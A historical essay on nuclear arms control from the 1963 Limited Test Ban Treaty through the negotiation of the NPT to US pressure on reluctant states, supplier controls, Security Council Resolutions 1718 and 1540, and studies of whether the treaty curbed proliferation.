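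The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept control of the test ban treaty's text. According to Atomicarchive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all three of them. In 1988 Mexico, Indonesia and four other countries proposed extending the ban to underground tests. Enough parties backed them to force a conference, which met in January 1991. The United States and Britain opposed the change, and either could have blocked it alone.

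France and China refused to sign the treaty. France had exploded its first bomb in 1960, and China was a year away from its own first test. The three powers had already carried out several hundred tests and could continue testing underground, which was harder and more expensive for a newcomer. French President Charles de Gaulle objected that the treaty would not reduce existing arsenals, and the Chinese government called it a fraud that would preserve a monopoly.

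In April 1963 France announced that it would move its test site to the Pacific, and Australia complained. A French note of 6 September, which Australia later attached to its *Application Instituting Proceedings* (1973) at the International Court of Justice, accused Australia of double standards. The Soviet Union had tested a 58-megaton bomb in 1961, and the United States had used Christmas Island, with Australia's agreement, for about twenty tests in 1962. Australia replied that it had not been silent about other countries' tests and that the new treaty had changed the situation. France began testing in Polynesia in 1966, and Australia counted 29 explosions there by the end of 1972, all in the atmosphere.

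### The case against France

Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice on 9 May 1973. They had no direct claim under the test ban treaty because France had never joined it. Australia cited the treaty, along with a Latin American treaty and a dozen General Assembly resolutions, as evidence that attitudes to atmospheric testing had changed. It claimed that every state and its people had a right to be free from such tests "by any country". If the judges had accepted this claim, the treaty's main rule would have applied to France without its consent.

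Australia also made two narrower claims that did not depend on a general ban. It argued that dropping fallout on its territory without permission violated its sovereignty, and that polluting the sea and closing areas of the Pacific to ships and aircraft infringed the freedom of the high seas.

France said the Court had no jurisdiction and did not take part in the case. In June 1973 the judges ordered France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory while the case continued. France carried out further tests that summer and the next.

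The International Court of Justice never decided whether atmospheric tests were illegal. During 1974 French leaders said several times that the tests were coming to an end. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference on 25 July that the current round would be the last, and on 11 October his defence minister said there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. In the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the judges held that these statements together bound France in law. The promise needed no acceptance or reply from other states, which could rely on it and demand that France keep it. The Court found, by nine votes to six, that Australia already had what it wanted, so there was nothing left to decide. It ruled similarly in New Zealand's case.

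The reasoning was convenient for a court whose orders France had ignored. The judges said they should interpret statements limiting a state's freedom narrowly, but then treated French remarks to journalists as showing an intention to be bound. France had always denied that any rule required it to stop. Australia's attorney-general had told the Senate in September that "in legal terms, Australia has nothing from the French Government" to protect it from more tests. Four of the dissenting judges, including Onyeama and Dillard, objected in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* that Australia's basic claim was for a declaration that the tests were illegal, which a promise to stop did not provide. In 1986 a chamber of the Court was more cautious and declined to treat a press remark by Mali's head of state as a binding promise.

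One judge in the majority, Petrén, did discuss whether customary law banned the tests, and concluded in *Separate Opinion of Judge Petrén* (1974) that it did not. He argued that such a rule could exist only if enough states capable of building nuclear weapons refrained from atmospheric tests because they thought the law forbade testing, and he saw no proof of that. China had just exploded a powerful bomb in the atmosphere, and most of the countries that received fallout had not protested that the tests broke the law. He also noted that a ban could divide the world into states that had nuclear weapons and states that did not.

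Petrén also argued that the treaty's withdrawal clause showed the signatories did not think custom already banned the tests. This argument is weaker, since a state can leave a treaty and still be bound by a customary rule with the same content. But he was probably right that custom did not ban the tests in 1974. Under the North Sea test, the practice of specially affected states has to be virtually uniform, and two of the five countries with nuclear weapons were still testing in the atmosphere. Even if a rule had formed, France had openly refused it since 1963 and had a good case for being a persistent objector. These points do not settle Australia's narrower claim about fallout on its own territory, which the Court also left unanswered.

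France moved its tests underground and kept its promise to stop testing in the atmosphere. It had faced protests, trade union boycotts and a New Zealand frigate sent to the test zone, but by then underground tests could also meet its needs. When France announced a new underground series in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case. The judges refused because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests. China, which like France had not joined the treaty, carried out its last atmospheric test in 1980 and announced in 1986 that it would hold no more of them.

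### From the Irish resolution to a deal on Germany

The test ban still allowed a government to build a bomb, as long as it tested underground or not at all. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, had been campaigning since 1958 for a separate agreement to stop nuclear weapons spreading. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted his resolution calling for a treaty that would bar the nuclear powers from handing over control of their weapons and other states from making or acquiring any. Ireland, a small neutral country, had therefore proposed dividing states into two classes with different duties before Washington and Moscow agreed on any such rules.

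China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made the spread of nuclear weapons an urgent concern. American officials worried that India and Japan might follow, while the Soviet government worried most about West Germany. The United States was then considering a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several allies, including West Germany. Moscow saw this as a way to give Germans access to the bomb. The United States submitted a draft treaty in August 1965 that would have allowed such a fleet, and the Soviet Union replied in September with one that ruled it out.

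They submitted these drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which the two powers co-chaired. Each alliance had five seats, though France left its seat empty, and non-aligned countries had eight: Brazil, Burma, Egypt (then the United Arab Republic), Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. These eight countries drafted General Assembly Resolution 2028, which passed by 93 votes to none in November 1965. It required a treaty with no loopholes and "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The treaty also had to be a step towards disarmament, include workable provisions to make it effective, and leave countries free to set up regional nuclear-weapon-free zones.

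The eight non-aligned members also tried to set the terms in Geneva. According to the committee's 1966 report to the United Nations, they submitted a joint memorandum on non-proliferation on 19 August, two days after one on banning all nuclear tests. A declassified history from the U.S. Department of State (2018) also records an effort in 1966 to produce a non-aligned draft treaty. But the committee went on to negotiate a text that came from the United States and the Soviet Union.

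The breakthrough came in private talks in the autumn of 1966, when President Lyndon Johnson gave up on the NATO fleet and the Soviet Union stopped trying to outlaw NATO's existing nuclear arrangements. The two sides agreed that nuclear powers would not transfer weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". The United States interpreted this as allowing it to keep bombs in West Germany under American control and consult its allies about using them. American officials gave the allies this interpretation in writing and showed it to Soviet diplomats, who did not object.

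Hunt's *The Nuclear Club* (2022), a history of the treaty's origins, describes a near-universal regime that the two powers led and other countries helped draft as colonial rule was ending. According to New Books Network's summary of the book, a perceived threat to their pre-eminence drove Washington, Moscow and London more than fear of nuclear war did.

### The draft of August 1967 and the final text

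On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet co-chairmen of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee each gave it the same draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* (Johnson, 1967), the president addressed the complaint that some countries had nuclear weapons and others did not. He said the issue was instead whether nations would agree "to prevent a bad situation from becoming worse". The National Security Archive's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* contains a dispatch instructing American embassies to present the draft to governments at the highest appropriate level and ask for their support.

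The two powers revised the draft in January and March 1968, and again in May during the General Assembly debate. The draft grew from eight articles to eleven.

| Subject and final article | Joint draft, August 1967 | Final text, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer (I) | Nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear explosives or help other states to make them | Unchanged |
| Acquisition (II) | Other states may not receive or make nuclear explosives | Unchanged |
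| Inspection (III) | Blank | International inspection of all peaceful nuclear material in non-nuclear states |
| Peaceful use (IV) | A right to develop nuclear energy and take part in exchanges of information | Adds a duty to facilitate exchanges, which now include equipment and materials |
| Peaceful explosions (V) | Mentioned in the preamble | Non-nuclear parties are to share the benefits at low cost |
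| Disarmament (VI) | Mentioned in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith |
| Regional zones (VII) | Mentioned in the preamble | A separate article preserves the right to create them |
| Amendments (VIII) | Bind all parties once enough have ratified | Bind only the parties that ratify |
| Reviews (VIII) | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority wants them |
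| Entry into force (IX) | Requires ratification by every nuclear-weapon state that signs, and by other states | Requires ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others |
| Duration (X) | Unlimited | 25 years, after which a majority decides how long to extend it |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This definition was already in the first joint draft and covered the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. A country that tested later could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons.

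The change to the amendment rule mattered to states worried about consent. Under the August draft, a government could have joined the treaty and later been bound by an amendment it had voted against. The nuclear-weapon parties still have a veto over amendments, as does every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

### Who pressed for what

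Mexico did most to change the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its delegate, Alfonso García Robles, had just led the negotiations for the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. In September 1967 he proposed moving the provisions on disarmament and regional nuclear-weapon-free zones from the preamble into binding articles, and making support for peaceful nuclear energy a duty. His disarmament article would have required the nuclear powers to negotiate an end to all nuclear tests and weapons manufacture, and the elimination of their stockpiles. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a disarmament article but left out these specific measures. Under Article VI, "each of the Parties", not only the nuclear powers, undertakes to negotiate "in good faith on effective measures" to end the arms race and disarm.

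Sweden's delegation, under Alva Myrdal, strengthened this wording a little in early 1968. The measures now had to concern nuclear disarmament specifically, and the arms race was to end "at an early date", though neither Sweden nor Mexico obtained a deadline. Sweden also obtained reviews every five years, at which other governments could ask the nuclear powers what they had done.

West Germany had no seat in Geneva and did not belong to the UN, but the treaty could hardly succeed without it. Franz Josef Strauss, its finance minister, called the treaty a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions". The government worried that foreign inspectors would learn its industrial secrets and that its reactor makers would lose business to American competitors that nobody inspected. West Germany, Italy and their partners in Euratom, the European nuclear community, already had a joint inspectorate and wanted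 to keep it, but the Soviet Union did not want them to inspect themselves.

This was why Article III was blank in August 1967. The U.S. State Department's declassified history lists German, Italian and Japanese objections to a Soviet compromise of 1 September, letters between the German foreign minister and his American counterpart, and five principles Euratom drew up in October. On 2 December Johnson offered to open American nuclear sites to the IAEA, except those directly important to national security, and Britain made a similar offer. Both offers were voluntary, and the Soviet Union did not match them.

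The final Article III requires every non-nuclear party to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting that check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. States can negotiate the arrangements with the IAEA separately or as a group, so Euratom could keep its own inspectors, supervised by the agency. Parties may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only under safeguards, and exporters later based their own controls on this rule.

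Italy and West Germany also opposed a permanent treaty, because an industrial country that gave up nuclear weapons could not know what its alliances or its neighbours' arsenals would look like decades later. Italy proposed a fixed term, renewable only for parties that wanted to continue. The two powers agreed to a first term of 25 years but left any extension to a majority vote, so a state in the minority would have to accept the result or withdraw. Article X allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

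India and Brazil wanted the right to make nuclear explosives for digging canals and harbours, a use that American and Soviet engineers then considered promising. Both powers refused, arguing that a device for moving earth could also destroy a city. Article V instead offered such explosions as a low-cost service, but the idea soon lost favour and the service was never provided.

### Promises of protection

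Non-nuclear states also asked what would happen if someone threatened them with the weapons they had given up. In February 1966 Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin offered to include in the treaty a ban on using nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties that had none on their territory. Many non-aligned governments liked the idea. The United States opposed it because the ban would not have covered West Germany, where American weapons were stationed, and because NATO was prepared to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet bloc attacked with conventional forces.

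The treaty contains no security guarantee. The two powers and Britain took the question to the UN Security Council, which adopted Resolution 255 on 19 June 1968 by ten votes to none, with Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstaining. In the resolution, the Council recognised that a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state, or the threat of one, would require the Council to act immediately, "above all its nuclear-weapon State permanent members". It also welcomed the three governments' promises to help any non-nuclear party to the treaty that became a victim.

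This added little to the UN Charter, under which the Security Council could already respond to aggression. Any permanent member could veto the response, even if it was the attacker. The three governments did not promise to refrain from using nuclear weapons themselves.

### The vote in June 1968

The co-chairmen hoped that the committee would endorse the treaty before the General Assembly saw it. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* records a lunch on 26 August 1967 at which the chief American negotiator, William Foster, said that getting a recommendation from the committee in some form was most important. His Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, replied that the committee could endorse the treaty as a body only if all its members agreed. They did not agree, and in March 1968 the co-chairmen sent the draft to New York with a report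 on the discussions.

On 12 June the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, according to the roll call published by the IAEA. France, Algeria, Argentina, Brazil and India were among the abstainers. Argentina and Algeria joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, but India has never joined.

Thirteen of the 21 abstentions came from African states. Niger and Sierra Leone were among them, although both had quickly ratified the Outer Space Treaty, which imposed the same prohibitions on all parties. Neither was likely to build a bomb, so the NPT would have restricted them little in practice.

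France said it would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty but would behave exactly like the states that did. It was not legally bound by the treaty and was under little pressure to join, but as a nuclear power it had its own reasons not to want more nuclear powers. It joined in 1992, as did China, which had denounced the treaty in 1968 as a plot by the two superpowers.

### Why India stayed out

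India had supported limits on nuclear weapons, signing the test ban in 1963 and helping to draft the principles of Resolution 2028. Its delegate in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, argued that the existing arsenals were the main danger and that a treaty should stop their growth as well as the appearance of new ones. India wanted the treaty to require the nuclear powers to stop making weapons, but Article VI obliged them only to negotiate.

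Security was India's more immediate concern. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. The treaty would recognise China as a nuclear-weapon state whether or not it joined, while India would have to renounce nuclear weapons permanently or withdraw. In 1967 Indian envoys sought a joint security guarantee from Washington and Moscow but did not get one. Resolution 255 fell short of such a guarantee, and India abstained on it too.

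India also objected to inspections that applied only to non-nuclear states, and to the ban on peaceful explosives. Trivedi said in 1967 that these states might tolerate apartheid in nuclear weapons but not in the peaceful development of atomic energy. The objection to the explosives ban was more self-interested than the one about arsenals, because the right to make peaceful explosives would also have given India a route to the bomb. But India was right that the treaty's duties were unequal. Because India refused to sign, the treaty did not bar it from building nuclear weapons.

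### Imposed rule or bargain

*Negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Popp, Horovitz and Wenger, 2017) makes the case that the treaty was imposed, and the title of its opening chapter calls the result a "discriminatory regime". On this reading, later accounts largely idealised the treaty as a grand bargain between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The two powers negotiated the central prohibitions in private, and Articles I and II did not change after August 1967. The two powers also chose a cut-off date that classed them both as nuclear-weapon states, and decided which amendments to accept.

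But the same chapter title also mentions small and middle powers, which obtained substantial changes to the treaty. The August 1967 draft had no article on disarmament and no end date. Even the basic division between nuclear and non-nuclear states followed the Irish resolution. The historian John Maurer's review places Hunt between the traditional and revisionist accounts, because Hunt traces the treaty to bargains among the superpowers, their allies and the decolonising world.

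The changes to the treaty suggest that other countries had some, but limited, influence. They could add provisions that required little of the two powers or let those powers decide how to carry them out. They failed when they asked for a deadline for disarmament, a ban on nuclear use or compulsory inspection of the nuclear powers. The Euratom countries did better than most on inspections, probably because the Soviet Union wanted a treaty largely to keep West Germany from getting the bomb. Mexico had no comparable leverage, but it had just shown that a regional ban could work, and its proposals gave the two powers a way to win votes.

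The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and about sixty states signed that day. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August delayed US Senate approval until March 1969. The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970, binding the three depositary governments and just over forty other states. West Germany, Italy and Japan had signed but not ratified. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa had not signed.

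## How reluctant states were pressed to follow the nuclear rules, 1970–2008

When the NPT took effect in 1970, several of the countries best able to build a bomb had not joined. By 2008 every member of the United Nations except India, Israel and Pakistan had joined at some point. Much of this was due to pressure, usually from Washington, on governments that needed something from the United States. The treaty itself could not make states join, since they had no duties under it until they ratified, and several governments worked on weapons even after joining.

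### Allies who needed protection

In 1971 President Richard Nixon withdrew about 20,000 of the roughly 60,000 American soldiers in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee feared that his country might face North Korea alone, and his government began secret work on nuclear weapons. It arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which would separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Plutonium can be used in new fuel or in bombs.

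South Korea signed the NPT in 1968 but ratified it only in April 1975, under pressure from the United States and Canada, which were selling it reactors. It kept the French contract, which the treaty allowed as long as inspectors had access to the plant. American officials then warned that the purchase would endanger the whole relationship, including military support and a loan for the next power station. Park's government cancelled the plant in January 1976.

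Threatening to withdraw American protection from South Korea was risky, because fear of losing it had started the country's nuclear weapons programme. In 1977, after President Jimmy Carter announced that the remaining American ground troops would leave, South Korea's foreign minister said publicly that the country might reconsider nuclear weapons. Carter suspended the withdrawal two years later. Lanoszka (2018) argues in *Atomic Assurance* that an ally's economic and technological dependence on the United States did more to stop a programme than military threats. South Korea fits this argument well, since it needed foreign reactors, fuel and credit to expand its power industry.

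Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970, but its scientists had begun weapons research after China's 1964 test and were acquiring a Canadian research reactor of the type India used to make plutonium. In 1976, after reports of secret reprocessing, Washington got Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, to promise that the island would not reprocess fuel. The following year it made Taiwan dismantle some of its equipment. The work resumed in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of the nuclear institute who had been informing for the CIA, left for the United States. American officials then demanded that Taiwan shut the reactor permanently, and Taiwan complied. The American defence treaty had lapsed in 1980, but Taiwan still bought its weapons and the fuel for its power stations from the United States.

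*In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017), a dissertation based on declassified American records, finds that American security guarantees were generally useful in preventing proliferation, but that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all went some way towards nuclear weapons despite having one. South Korea and Taiwan continued their work even after ratifying the NPT. Ratification gave inspectors a right of entry and gave Washington grounds to object when the treaty was broken, but the governments stopped because of what they stood to lose.

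### What the sellers refused to sell

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. The test did not violate the NPT because India had never joined the treaty.

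Supplier governments responded by changing the terms of sale. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London in 1975, initially in secret. France took part although it had not joined the NPT. By 1977 the group, which later became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had fifteen members and had agreed on guidelines that the IAEA published in early 1978. A buyer of any item on a common list had to promise not to use it for explosives, accept safeguards on it, guard it against theft and obtain similar promises before reselling it. Suppliers also agreed to "exercise restraint" in selling plants for reprocessing or uranium enrichment, the two ways of making material for a bomb.

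The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are political commitments, which each member government applies through its own export laws. They do not legally bind buyers, but a country that refuses the conditions does not get the equipment. In 1992 the group made major sales to any non-nuclear-weapon state conditional on safeguards covering all of that state's nuclear material. A state outside the NPT that wanted to import a reactor then had to accept, in practice, the inspections that the treaty required of its members.

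Supplier controls closed one route to the bomb for Pakistan, but it took another. In March 1976 it signed a contract with France for a reprocessing plant. The United States objected, and in 1978 the French government, which had become more cautious about such exports, backed out. But Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, had already brought home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan bought many of the components from European firms. Much of this equipment also had ordinary industrial uses and was not on the suppliers' list, and the group did not agree on controls for such goods until 1992.

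### American sanctions laws

In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed the Symington and Glenn amendments, which cut off most economic and military aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology without meeting certain conditions. The Glenn amendment also applied to non-nuclear-weapon states that tested a device. Congress wrote the sanctions into law to make it harder for a president to overlook a friendly country's nuclear programme.

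The United States eased its pressure on Pakistan when it needed Pakistan's help. President Carter cut off aid in April 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said at the time that the United States still objected to the nuclear programme but "will now set that aside for the time being". Hal Brands quotes the remark in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of reviews edited by Thomas Maddux and Diane Labrosse. In 1981 Congress allowed President Ronald Reagan to waive the sanctions, and Pakistan received a $3.2 billion aid package.

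The Pressler amendment of 1985 allowed US aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so until 1989. In October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify, and most aid stopped. By then Pakistan could assemble a bomb. It tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, two weeks after India did, and the United States imposed sanctions on both countries. It lifted most of the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when it again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

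### What inspectors could find

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards. IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and reported nothing seriously wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors working under a Security Council mandate found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha. The earlier inspectors had mainly checked the material that Iraq declared, and the agency had made little use of its powers to look elsewhere.

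The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which a state provides more information about its nuclear work and lets inspectors visit places it has not declared as holding nuclear material. Each state decides whether to accept it. Egypt, for example, declined despite an American campaign that the Arms Control Association's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* describes.

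NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* notes that the viability of an arms control agreement also depends on how quickly violations are detected and on the response to them. Inspectors can report a country to the Security Council, but they cannot punish it. Ambiguity about what they have found can even make it easier for a government to back down. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that because nuclear technology has civilian uses, a government caught with a weapons programme can give it up while denying that it ever had one, and so avoid embarrassment at home. South Korea, for example, had described its reprocessing plant as part of its energy plans, so it could cancel the plant without admitting to a weapons programme.

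### North Korea and the Security Council

North Korea needed much less from other countries. In the late 1970s it decided to build a reactor at Yongbyon that would run on natural uranium and not require heavy water. According to *North Korea Defied Theoretical Odds* (2018), it chose this design to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, after the United States asked the Soviet Union to persuade it.

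Inspections began only in 1992, and the IAEA soon found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. When the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. The Security Council merely called on it to reconsider, with China abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze the reactor in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors, but the deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal, claiming that only one day of the notice period remained. The parties to the NPT have never formally decided whether it left.

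Five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII. The resolution orders North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and requires all states to stop selling it major arms, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. The order applies whether or not North Korea is still a party to the NPT, so it binds North Korea even without its consent to the treaty. By contrast, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Council called on them to stop developing such weapons but did not act under Chapter VII.

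North Korea ignored the order and had carried out six nuclear tests by the end of 2017. The Council responded to each with further sanctions or other measures, and by 2017 it had banned most of the country's exports. According to the Fourth Freedom Forum's *Getting the Balance Right* (2021), neither the sanctions nor President Donald Trump's meetings with Kim Jong-un in 2018 and 2019 halted the programme, and North Korea kept producing highly enriched uranium. The United States had no alliance or trade with North Korea that it could threaten to end. China could have done far more damage, since it supplied most of North Korea's fuel and bought most of its exports, but it feared a collapse on its border more than a nuclear-armed North Korea.

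### Resolution 1540

The NPT places duties on governments, but by 2003 private dealers were making some of the most dangerous sales. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, had built a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A company in Malaysia made some of the parts for Libya without breaking Malaysian export law. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Security Council to require every country to outlaw such trade. Khan confessed on television the following February.

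The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII. It covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them, and defines a non-state actor as any person or entity that acts without a state's lawful authority. Every state must:

- give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain or use these weapons
- pass and enforce laws that bar non-state actors from making, acquiring, moving or using them, and from helping or financing others to do so
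- account for and physically protect weapons-related materials
- police its borders against smuggling, and control exports, transit and the financing of such trade, with penalties for violations

The resolution asked all states to report within six months on what they had done, and set up a committee to examine the reports. It left each government to decide what "appropriate effective" laws and controls should look like. It also stated that none of these duties changed the rights and obligations of parties to existing treaties such as the NPT.

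The five permanent members negotiated the draft among themselves for about six months before the ten elected members received it in March 2004. China insisted on removing a reference to intercepting ships. Other governments complained about being left out, and on 22 April the Council held an open meeting where about fifty countries spoke. Pakistan, then an elected member, was the strongest critic. Its ambassador, Munir Akram, argued that the Council had no right to legislate for the world, and that a body in which five nuclear powers held vetoes should not supervise disarmament and non-proliferation. India said it would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed. Britain assured members that the text did not authorise force, and Pakistan eventually voted for it.

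The complaint had a serious legal basis. The Council's enforcement powers were designed for particular crises, such as an invasion. This time the Council was setting permanent rules on a general danger, as it had done once before, in its resolution on terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A treaty would have needed each state's ratification. Supporters replied that the UN Charter lets the Council decide what threatens the peace and doesn't confine it to particular conflicts. Spain's ambassador accepted that the Council was legislating and said it should therefore consult non-members and act by consensus. No court has ruled on the question. The Council's legal power seems hard to deny, since all members agreed to the Charter and its text doesn't limit the Council to particular conflicts, but this doesn't resolve Akram's objection about who sits on the Council.

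Compliance has been wide but uneven. By mid-2008, nearly four years after the deadline, 155 states had sent a first report. Many of the rest were small states with few officials and little relevant industry. In 2011 the committee counted about 140 states with laws against these weapons, up from 65 in 2006. These counts show how many states have passed laws but little about how well they enforce them. The Council has not punished any state simply for failing to comply.

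The laws of states outside the NPT are better evidence of the resolution's reach. Pakistan passed an export control act in September 2004, and India passed a broader law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005. But Pakistan was also under American pressure over Khan, and India also wanted access to American technology. Malaysia did not pass a strategic trade law until 2010, shortly before its prime minister went to Washington for a summit on nuclear security. The resolution created a legal duty for all three within a day, but governments seem to have acted on it when they also wanted something from the United States.

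### Why the superpowers restrained their own friends

American pressure on reluctant states would have achieved less if the Soviet Union had protected them. Scholars had usually explained the NPT as either a cartel of the nuclear powers or a grand bargain. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman used a game-theoretic model to argue that each explanation depends on the other.

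The model includes two superpowers and other states, some of which are clients of one superpower. Most of the other states prefer a world where none of them has the bomb to one where many do. A few, the potential spoilers, want the bomb whatever the others do.

A client with nuclear weapons strengthens its superpower patron's side against the rival, and until well into the 1960s both superpowers saw advantages in helping selected allies. The United States shared weapons designs with Britain, and the Soviet Union gave China technical help until 1959. But a nuclear-armed client needs its patron less and is more likely to defy it, so a superpower keeps its influence over its clients by stopping them from arming. France left NATO's military command in 1966, six years after its first nuclear test, and China had broken with Moscow by the time it tested.

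Each superpower still has reason to worry about the other. If Washington restrains West Germany and South Korea while Moscow lets its own allies acquire nuclear weapons, the balance of power shifts towards Moscow. Moscow could also protect a state that Washington is trying to stop. Collusion therefore holds only if both superpowers value control over their clients more than the strength that armed clients would add, and if each expects the other to do its part. Cooperation also lets them share the burden of enforcement.

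Two superpowers can threaten three or four determined governments, but not forty, so most states have to comply willingly. They will do so only if they expect the superpowers to stop their neighbours from building nuclear weapons, since otherwise their own restraint would leave them at a disadvantage. On this account, the treaty's bargain persuades enough states to comply that the superpowers can coerce the few that refuse, which in turn keeps the bargain attractive to the rest.

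Coe and Vaynman support the model with documents on how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the NPT, and with a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. According to Leopoldo Nuti's review in *Article Review Forum 68*, the evidence of collusion is abundant and includes joint pressure on states to accept the treaty and refusals to help those that wanted weapons. In a well-known case from August 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa appeared to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. Western governments demanded an explanation, and South Africa abandoned the site. It later built six bombs in secret, then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991.

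Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China caused the change of policy. He thinks the Soviet Union cared mainly about West Germany, and that both sides wanted to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, while a West German one could bring a third world war. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test. This fits a narrower version of the argument, in which the superpowers colluded over the cases that frightened them and tolerated others when it suited them.

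Julia Macdonald, another of the reviewers, asks what happens to the arrangement without two superpowers to share the burden. After the Cold War, the United States kept enforcing the rules largely on its own, which partly answers her question. Bell (2023) argues that this is becoming harder, because the sources of American influence are declining and Washington will have to "pay more" for future deals. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation the regime depended on.

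### How much difference the rules made

More than thirty states have explored nuclear weapons, and nine have them. In *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), Tom Sauer points out that this is four more than in 1968, which is a failure if every additional nuclear state is a problem. Rebecca Davis Gibbons replies there that, before the treaty, many people expected far more nuclear states. Those predictions are weak evidence of the treaty's effect, though, because they may simply have been wrong.

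Any comparison of NPT members with non-members has a selection problem. Ireland joined and has no bomb, but it never wanted one. If most states that join have no interest in nuclear weapons, members will have fewer weapons programmes even if the treaty has no effect.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used states' records of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined each was to make such commitments, then compared similarly inclined states that had and had not ratified the NPT. Those that had ratified were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This removes part of the problem, but a government that generally favors treaties may still have a particular reason to want nuclear weapons or to avoid them.

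Earlier results conflict. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* refers to 13 quantitative studies and raises the possibility that statistics cannot isolate the treaty's effect. Weapons programmes are rare, and almost every country has joined the treaty, so there are few states to compare. Supporters can point out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* However, North Korea gained much of its expertise while a member and built its bombs around the time it left.

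In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that the low success rate of sanctions is misleading because governments consider the risk of sanctions before they start a nuclear weapons programme. Those that depend heavily on the United States are deterred, so the ones that go ahead and are sanctioned are the isolated regimes best able to withstand it. If this is right, dependence on the United States should have discouraged new programmes mainly after the laws of the late 1970s made sanctions credible. Miller found support for this in global data from 1950 to 2000, a list of American sanctions episodes, and the South Korean and Taiwanese cases. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

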